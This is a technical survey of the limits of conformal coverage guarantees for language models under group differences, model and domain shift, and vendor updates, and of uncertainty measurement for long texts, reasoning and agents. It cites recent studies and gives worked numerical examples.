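A conformal guarantee holds for any score, even one that doesn't distinguish a model's ignorance from a question with many answers. But two limits start to matter once a system has users. The guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a system returns sets of candidate answers with a coverage target of 90%. Its sets contain a right answer 99% of the time for nine tenths of the questions, but only 9% of the time for the other tenth. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.90, so the system meets its target. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients on average and wrong for every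 patient under 25, provided that coverage is high enough among older patients.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the share of hard questions rises from one tenth to three tenths, coverage falls to 72%, even though the system does as well as before on each kind of question.

Differences between groups are smaller in practice but still large enough to matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn et al., 2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's method of deleting doubtful claims to long answers on eight kinds of subject. A single threshold was used for all eight, with the aim that 80% of answers would contain no false claim. With Gemma 3 12B (2025), the actual share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

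### Why no method can cover every question

A user would prefer a guarantee for the question they asked, but no useful method can give one without further assumptions. If one question in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a calibration set of 99 questions has a 99% chance of containing none of that kind. The set would then almost always look the same whatever the right answers to those questions were, so a method that must cover the right answer, whatever it is, has to return nearly every possible answer. The argument gets stronger as the group of questions gets smaller, so it is strongest for a single question.

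Barber and colleagues state the formal result for numerical predictions, such as a change in blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage for every individual, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every individual. The exceptions are individuals whose exact combination of features is common enough to recur. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being true.

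Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An operator can meet it by raising average coverage. If only 1% of all sets miss the right answer, even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the questions, that tenth has a miss rate of 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible tenth therefore requires sets about as large as 99% average coverage does.

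### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The result doesn't rule out guarantees for a short list of groups. If the groups don't overlap, an operator can calibrate each one separately on its own labelled examples. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) also covers overlapping groups, such as those defined by medical specialty and by the source of the question. Its method fits a threshold that depends on features of the question. For a 90% target, the fit penalizes a threshold that is too lenient nine times as heavily as one that is too strict by the same amount. Fitting a single number this way gives the usual 90% threshold, and adding a term for each group adjusts the threshold so that every group reaches 90%.

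A coverage guarantee that holds within each group of questions also holds overall when the mix of groups changes. If coverage is 90% in each group, it is 90% on average however many questions come from each.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the popularity of the person's page. The fitted threshold kept the error rate at its target by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

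Their other method lets the guaranteed probability vary between answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% guarantee that no false claim remained removed almost the whole answer. The adaptive version aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports whatever probability it can support. For this question, it kept nearly everything and reported a 63% chance that no false claim remained. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of false claims. Filtering at a fixed 90% kept an average of 24% of the claims with a standard score, or 39% with a learned combination of four scores. Reporting 63% is honest, but that probability is probably too low for someone deciding about a vaccine.

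Rubashevskii and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to train a small network, so they don't need a list of groups. The network predicts from the prompt how much uncertainty a claim can have before false claims start to appear. They then divide each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and calibrate one threshold on the rest of the data. If the predicted limit is 0.2 for an artwork and 0.5 for a film, a claim with an uncertainty of 0.3 gets a score of 1.5 if it is about the artwork and 0.6 if it is about the film. A threshold of 1 would delete the artwork claim and keep the film claim.

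The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, again with a target of 80%.

| Subject | No false claim, one threshold | No false claim, adaptive | Claims removed, one threshold | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
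| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Films | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. The theorem still covers only the average over all subjects, so the improvement within each subject is an experimental finding. Results for single subjects also varied more from one random split of the data to the next.

Both versions remove about four fifths of the claims, including about 81% of the true ones, and leave fewer than five claims per answer. In the same test, Cherian and colleagues' method, which was given the subject of each question, reached 81% to 83% on every subject but removed 85% to 93% of the claims.

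### The same model at a different precision or temperature

The operator may change how the model runs even when groups and weights stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two settings that operators often change, numerical precision and temperature. They compared model weights stored in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but slightly changes the model's probabilities. They set the temperature to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, which gave twelve combinations of precision and temperature.

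They ran eight open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four question sets. MMLU-Pro has hard exam questions with up to ten options, and CommonsenseQA has five options per question. In DBpedia-14, the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, and MobileActions involves phone commands. For each setting, they calibrated a threshold with a 90% target and measured coverage in that setting and in the other eleven.

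The table shows coverage when the deployed model runs at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. (The MobileActions averages are calculated from the results for each model.)

| Question set | Calibrated in the same setting | Calibrated in another setting, average | Calibrated in another setting, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
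| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the answer sets missed the right option 36% of the time instead of 10%, even though the questions and the trained model were the same.

Changing the temperature after calibration can drop correct answers from the returned set. Suppose three options have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. They become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2, and 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. If calibration at temperature 2 leads to a rule that keeps every option above 0.15, the program returns all three options at temperature 2 but only the first two at 0.5, so it misses the answer whenever the third option is right. On MMLU-Pro, the average set shrank from 7.1 options with matched calibration to 4.0 without it.

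A temperature of 0.5 was the hardest case. At 4-bit precision, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.842 over all four deployment temperatures. Elsewhere, even the direction of the error was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, mismatched coverage for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.946 at temperature 0.5, above the target, but averaged 0.567 over the four temperatures.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that precision and temperature can each cause the problem alone. Their averages don't separate the two well, because nine of the eleven mismatched settings differ from the deployed one in temperature. An operator who runs the model can avoid the temperature problem by computing the score at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write its answers.

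If the operator doesn't know which of twelve settings will be in use, a worst-case threshold can cover them all. The operator calibrates in each setting and uses the loosest of the resulting thresholds everywhere. A looser threshold never removes an option, so coverage is at least 90% in each of the twelve settings, though it isn't guaranteed in any other. The same labelled questions can be used for every calibration, so this takes more computation but no more labels.

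The drawback is larger answer sets. The figures below are averages over the four temperatures at 4-bit precision, calculated from each model's results.

| Question set | Matched: coverage | Matched: answers per set | Worst-case: coverage | Worst-case: answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.98 | 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.91 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 3.8 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
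| MobileActions | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.6 |

A set of almost nine options out of at most ten is nearly useless, although these small models needed seven even with matched calibration. At temperature 0.5 alone, the worst-case threshold enlarged the MMLU-Pro sets much less, from 7.1 options to 7.5, because the threshold for that temperature was already close to the loosest. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the current setting from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0.5, this produced even larger sets than the worst-case threshold, because the method must split its allowed error between inferring the setting and covering the answer.

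### When the questions change

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested abrupt changes of subject by calibrating on one of 17 subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The target coverage was 90%. Each of the sixteen open models, from 2023 and early 2024, fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

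Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A classifier learns to distinguish calibration questions from new ones using numerical representations of their text. If there are equal numbers of each, a calibration question that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new has a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and one given a 25% chance has a weight of 1/3. The threshold is then calculated as usual but with these weights, plus some extra weight to make it more cautious.

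Weighting the calibration questions raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where coverage had been lowest, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 25 of 100 calibration questions have a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1/3, the effective sample size is only about 43 equally weighted questions.

Reweighting doesn't restore the full guarantee either. Lin and colleagues' theorem guarantees 90% minus a gap, which depends on how differently the model's scores behave on old and new questions. Measuring that gap requires labelled answers to the new questions. The method also needs a batch of new prompts before it can set a threshold, so it can't help the first users who ask about a new subject.

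Questions that an adversary chooses in order to make the system fail are not exchangeable with ordinary calibration questions, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### When the vendor changes the model

Many deployers rent a model by sending requests to an API address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that vendors update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing that address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists lower precision, a new system prompt, and replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original as possible changes. Any of these can shift the scores, as the change in precision and temperature did in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests.

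Such changes are common enough to plan for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints from ten vendors over more than four months. The researchers requested the probabilities of a single token each time and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints (15%). All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two vendors replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

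*Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly, coverage can collapse before accuracy does, so an accuracy test may not reveal the loss of coverage. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises a related problem for accountability, since a published evaluation may describe a different model from the one people use.

A deployer who detects a change can run the calibration questions through the new version and set a new threshold. This needs no new labels if the questions are multiple-choice or have an answer key, but for long answers someone has to check the new version's claims, which will differ from the old ones. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the deployer's tests, which works only if the vendor keeps the old version available in the meantime.

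### Recalibrating while the system runs

If the system learns the right answer after each question, it can adjust its threshold continually. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed error target with a level that moves after every question:

next level = current level + step × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.1. One miss in ten keeps the level steady, and more than that makes the sets larger.

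The proof needs no exchangeability. If the level falls below zero, the program returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above one, the program returns nothing, misses, and the level falls. The level therefore stays within a narrow range, which limits how far the misses can drift from the target. For a starting level of 10% and T questions,

|miss rate − 0.10| ≤ 0.91 / (0.01 × T)

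After 1,000 questions, the miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 it is within 0.9 points. These bounds hold for any sequence of questions and any change to the model.

The guarantee covers the whole period, so it allows bad weeks if good ones make up for them. A program that returned every possible answer nine times in ten and no answers the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10%. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets vary more in size. The greatest obstacle for a chatbot is feedback, since few users report whether an answer was right, and those who do may not be typical.

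Recalibration can also change what users see. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) compared pairs of independent calibrations of the same model on next-token prediction, using four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 5,000 examples per calibration. The two calibrations produced identical sets of candidate tokens in only 24% to 55% of cases, although the coverage guarantee held for both. Requiring identical sets is a strict test when the vocabulary has at least 50,000 tokens, but someone who repeats a question after a routine recalibration may still get a different set of answers, even if both calibrations are sound.

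### From benchmarks to working systems

All the coverage figures above come from benchmarks. Cherian and colleagues' medical test comes closest to professional use, but no doctor or patient relied on its output. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and only 201 of the more than 4,000 questions had gold-standard answers from physicians. The reported probabilities therefore describe agreement with the references, as judged by that model. Three of Lin's co-authors work at the reinsurer Munich Re, but their study also used exam questions. An error rate measured in a clinic or a law firm would be stronger evidence, because the questions, users and software would all be changing at once.

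### What a deployer could honestly promise

A deployer can't promise that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right, or that next year's users will see this year's error rate, but it can make a narrower promise. Suppose a company runs an open model on its own machines with fixed weights, precision, temperature and prompt. It sorts questions into five types and sets its thresholds on old data. At the end of November, experts check a sample of 200 answers the system gave to each type of question and find ten wrong in each sample.

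The upper bound on the error rate is just under 10% for each type at 99% confidence. By checking 1,000 answers in total, the company can therefore state with 95% confidence that November's error rate was at most 10% for all five types.

To extend the statement to December, the company has to assume that December's questions resemble November's within each type. The mix of the five types can change, but a new type of question, or harder questions of an existing type, would break the assumption. A fresh sample at the end of December would show whether the assumption held, but only after users had received the answers. If the company rents its model instead, it should say which version it tested. Whenever monitoring detects a change, it should withdraw the figure until it has checked a new sample.

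## Whether the methods reach long texts, reasoning and agents

Most of the evidence on uncertainty scores comes from questions that a word or a sentence can answer. But models now also write reports, reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and work as agents, which take a series of actions such as searching the web, running code or changing a customer's booking. These longer outputs are harder for experts to check. They can also go wrong in more places, and a single score for the whole output doesn't show where the errors are.

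### Why uncertainty adds up with length

Entropy extends to sequences through the chain rule. For a sequence of T steps,

H(all steps) = H(step 1) + H(step 2 | step 1) + … + H(step T | all earlier steps)

The entropy of a sequence is the sum of each step's average entropy given the steps before it. No term in the sum can be negative, so the total never falls as the sequence gets longer. If a model chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, the total is 3.25 nats after ten steps and 32.5 after a hundred.

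Total entropy is a poor guide to whether the result is right. Suppose an agent booking train tickets takes ten steps, and at each one it chooses at random between two equally good options, such as two websites with the same timetable. Its total entropy is 6.93 nats, yet it always books the right train. Another agent takes the same ten steps every time, so its entropy is zero, but it always books the wrong date. Dividing by the number of steps removes the effect of length but, like the geometric mean of token probabilities, can hide uncertainty about the one choice that matters.

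### What a 1% error rate per step implies

Suppose each step of a task fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

The 37% depends heavily on independence. If all the errors fall on the same few tasks, 1% of tasks fail at every step and the other 99% are flawless. If every task instead contains exactly one error, each time in a different place, no task is flawless. Each step fails 1% of the time in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a similar example to prove that confidence can be perfectly calibrated at each step and still give the wrong probability for the whole task when multiplied. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance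 that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With success rates of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.855, compared with 0.81 under independence.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in expert planner can find the shortest remaining plan at any point, so they counted a step as correct if it did not make that plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B (2026), multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no errors, but the measured chance was 62%. For all 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors clustered in the same runs, so assuming independence made the agent look less reliable than it was.

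Steps also differ in importance. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't recall an email it sent to the wrong person. In ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Both models' stated confidence in that action averaged above 84%. In about six in ten of these runs, the remaining plan later shrank back to its length before the error, so the agent had undone the damage. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using so many steps on repairs that too few remained to finish the task.

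### Scoring a text claim by claim

For a long text, a system can score each claim separately instead of adding up uncertainty. The 2024 *Nature* paper extended semantic entropy to paragraphs in this way. Farquhar and colleagues first considered regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions. They rejected this because a new sentence might describe a person's family where the original described their career. The two would differ in meaning even if the model had learned both facts. Their procedure has four steps:

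1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the claim's questions.

Suppose a biography gives a woman's year of birth as 1950, and the model, asked three times "When was she born?", answers 1950, 1948 and 1952. Counting the biography's 1950 as a fourth answer, the three years have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 nats. If all three new answers were 1950, the entropy would be zero.

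Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 (2023) wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. They labelled the 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. When they used the scores to reject doubtful claims, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy only until about 20% of the claims had been rejected. The biographies averaged 442 characters, so the experiment showed that the method can work on a short paragraph but did not test it on text as long as a report.

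The computation grows with the number of claims. A biography in this test had about seven claims, so asking two questions per claim and generating three answers to each would require about 42 extra answers. A report with 200 claims would require 1,200.

A simpler method avoids most of this. It samples several complete texts from the same prompt and uses them to score every claim in the original. A claim's score is the average probability that each new text entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto used a similar score to delete claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared this score with more complex ones, including the question-based method and networks that link claims to the texts supporting them. The simple score did as well or better across several models and datasets. Scoring claims generally worked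 better than scoring sentences, which can mix a true claim with a false one. Filtering out doubtful claims was highly effective at making the texts more factual.

The choice of formula matters when a sampled text doesn't mention a claim. Suppose a biography mentions a minor award, and for another sampled text that omits it, the entailment model gives 0.05 to entailment, 0.05 to contradiction and 0.90 to neutral. The text's support for the claim is 0.05 if support is the entailment probability, 0.95 if it is one minus the contradiction probability, and 0.5 if the neutral category is left out and the other two are rescaled. The first formula gives low support to true but minor details, while the second gives high support to invented details that no other text contradicts.

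Newer methods also try to separate what a model has learned from the text it has just written. *IUQ* (2026) questions the model about each claim outside its original context, so that earlier sentences can't lead it to repeat itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the model to list claims with calibrated confidences while it reasons, and to use those confidences to decide what to include. This training requires checking claims against outside sources.

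All these scores apply to the claims a text contains, but a report can contain only true claims and still omit the most important fact or draw the wrong conclusion.

### Many routes to one answer

Long reasoning raises a different problem, because a model can reach the same answer in many ways. The chain rule shows how to separate the two kinds of variation:

H(reasoning and answer) = H(answer) + H(reasoning | answer)

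If a model chooses equally among four valid methods and always answers 12, the total entropy is 1.39 nats, all of it in the second term. Semantic entropy over final answers measures only the first term, which is zero here. It therefore leaves out harmless differences in method, but also any evidence of error in the reasoning.

Several 2026 studies examined how uncertainty changes during a single reasoning attempt. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that, across five models and four datasets, the average entropy of each step fell during correct attempts and ended lower than in incorrect ones. The fall was weaker for two Qwen3 base models on two of the datasets. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that, on mathematics and logic problems, the pattern of uncertainty over time strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct.

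Entropy can also stay the same when a model's most likely answer changes. Suppose that midway through its reasoning, a model would answer 15 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, and by the end these probabilities are reversed. The entropy is 0.50 nats both times. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracked the probability of each answer and found that attempts with the same final answer and similar entropy curves could develop very differently.

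*TrAC* (2026) scores a single completed attempt by giving the model its earlier reasoning, asking for the answer again, and checking whether the two answers match. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines this result with token-level uncertainty from the original attempt. Across five benchmarks and three model families, the method outperformed agreement among eight complete attempts and used a fraction of the computation. But a model given its own flawed reasoning may well repeat the same wrong answer, so the method depends on the labelled training data for detecting such errors.

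### Adding users and tools

An agent's uncertainty doesn't come only from the model, because users and tools send it information it can't fully predict. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe each turn as an action by the agent, an observation that comes back, and an updated state, which holds the conversation so far and any databases. The chain rule then gives

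total uncertainty = uncertainty of the request + Σ (uncertainty of the action + uncertainty of the observation)

where each action and observation is conditional on what came before. With a single action and no observations, this reduces to the uncertainty of a question plus that of its answer. With several actions and no observations, it covers reasoning, and methods that use the average or the most uncertain step keep only part of the sum.

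Oh and colleagues tested existing scores on 114 retail tasks and 114 telecoms tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers. They ran each task once and averaged each score over the agent's actions. The table shows each score's AUROC for predicting task failure.

| Agent and domain | Tasks completed | Average surprise of tokens | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
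| GPT-4.1 (2025), retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026), retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecoms | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these figures are close to chance, and the last row is based on only four failed tasks. In telecoms, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones, so growing confidence did not indicate success.

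The scores in the table cover only the agent's actions. To include the observations, a system would have to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were. The agent's own token probabilities were a poor guide and differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer. A separate model prompted to predict the next message often came closer. Progress is also hard to measure, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label individual turns as right or wrong.

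### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty survive a conversation

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down once a model can ask questions. One of their examples is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. More training wouldn't help the model tell from this message alone which country the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model can ask, which makes the same uncertainty look epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it becomes aleatoric again.

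They also argue that researchers had not agreed on the terms even for simpler problems. Suppose a learner has ruled out every explanation of its data except two, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum, 0.69 nats of mutual information, if the term means disagreement among the remaining explanations, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many explanations remain. In experiments they cite, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates carried almost the same information.

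Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study which information a request leaves out, which follow-up questions would help, and how a model can express its remaining uncertainty in words. They accept that the old terms are still useful in training, such as for choosing which examples to learn from, and that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

Oh and colleagues' formulation avoids having to decide whether uncertainty about a customer's unstated preference is aleatoric or epistemic, but it requires a change to the plain chain rule. Suppose a customer wants one of four flights, and the agent considers them equally likely, so its uncertainty about the goal is 1.39 nats. The agent asks whether the customer prefers the morning or the evening, and the reply rules out two flights, which reduces that uncertainty to 0.69 nats. But the agent couldn't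 predict the reply, so the chain rule adds 0.69 nats to the total for the conversation. Oh and colleagues propose subtracting the information gained whenever an action gathers information and fits the evidence, and adding uncertainty for all other actions.

This answers the objection about labels but leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. Oh and colleagues only sketch how to build such a score, and it requires estimating mutual information, which is notoriously difficult. They also say that distinguishing an agent's ignorance from a choice between equally good actions is an open problem.

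### Forecasts made during a task

An agent can also state, at every step, how likely it is to complete the task. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the average gap between all these forecasts and the final outcomes, as in ordinary calibration error. They also break the results down by step, because forecasts that are too low early on and too high later can look accurate on average.

The tests covered 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and ALFWorld. The gaps in the table are the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten of the 50 steps and "late" means the last ten.

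| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. In ALFWorld, most successful runs end well before step 41, so runs still going by then usually fail. The models did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Recalibrating Qwen2.5's forecasts reduced overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

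Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the models' own forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, and recalibration brought their error below 0.001 only by making almost every forecast about 11%. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs significantly better than the step count did, while for Qwen2.5 the two were about equal (0.59 and 0.56).

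Multiplying the agent's stated confidence in each step so far gave a better score than its direct forecast for all three open models. The product's AUROC was 0.63 for Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, and 0.73 for Qwen3.5 and 0.66 for Llama in ALFWorld, and its calibration error was also lower. But in ALFWorld it ranked runs no better than the step count did, and multiplication compounds any overconfidence about single steps. If an agent states 95% confidence in each of four steps but is right 80% of the time, the product is 81%, while the chance that all four steps are right is 41% if errors are independent. Lin and colleagues saw this compounding when they gave Qwen2.5 chains of four unrelated questions, where calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence contributed about ten times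 as much to the calibration error as the correlation did.

### When a warning comes early enough

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured how early in an agent's run a score starts to predict failure. They ran five open models from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three benchmarks of difficult research questions, two of which require long web searches. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. At the end of a run, the average AUROC of this confidence was 0.85. Halfway through, it was about 0.60, and no other score did better. Even 90% of the way through, every score's AUROC was below 0.70.

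Agreement among answers also worked once the runs were complete. With eight complete runs per question, count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 for the two models tested. But an operator has to complete all eight runs before getting a warning.

Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence is uninformative because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the web-search benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little bearing on the result. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

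Coding tasks gave earlier warnings. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands that change files and settings, the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often there, perhaps because earlier commands have lasting effects. The pattern of actions may also give early warnings. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that the riskiest step in a failed run usually repeated earlier actions and made little progress, which a score for that step alone could miss.

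Acting on a weak early signal can stop many runs that would have succeeded. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 62 runs in 100 failed. Their figures imply that stopping every run with a confidence below 80% at the halfway point would stop about 38 of the 62 failures, but also 18 of the 38 successes. At the end of the run, the same threshold would flag about 30 runs, of which one or two were right. In their tests, restarting after an unconfident final answer gave higher accuracy than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider, for a similar number of steps.

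These results don't rule out a useful early score. A live system also couldn't apply the halfway threshold as tested, because the halfway point is known only after a run ends. Knowing the final length can make a predictor look better than it is. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, adding the final length to the step count raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65.

A high AUROC at an early step would still not show that a warning is useful, because it may already be too late to prevent the task from failing. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring the intervention advantage, an idea they take from earlier work. Like the rule for handing a question to an expert, it compares the expected value of intervening now with that of letting the agent continue.

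Suppose completing a task is worth $20 and asking a person for help costs $1. In one run, help would raise the chance of success from 40% to 55%, a gain worth $3. In another, it would raise the chance from 10% to 12%, a gain worth $0.40. Asking for help is worth the cost only in the first run, even though the second is more likely to fail.

An experiment could measure directly whether the score warns early enough for an intervention to help. Whenever the score crosses a threshold fixed in advance, the researchers would save the agent's state and randomly choose whether to intervene or let it continue. The warning is early enough if the average gain from intervening outweighs the drawbacks. To show that the score itself is useful, the gain should also be larger than that from the same number of interventions triggered by step count alone. Detecting an increase in success from 40% to 55% would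 take about 170 runs in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect.
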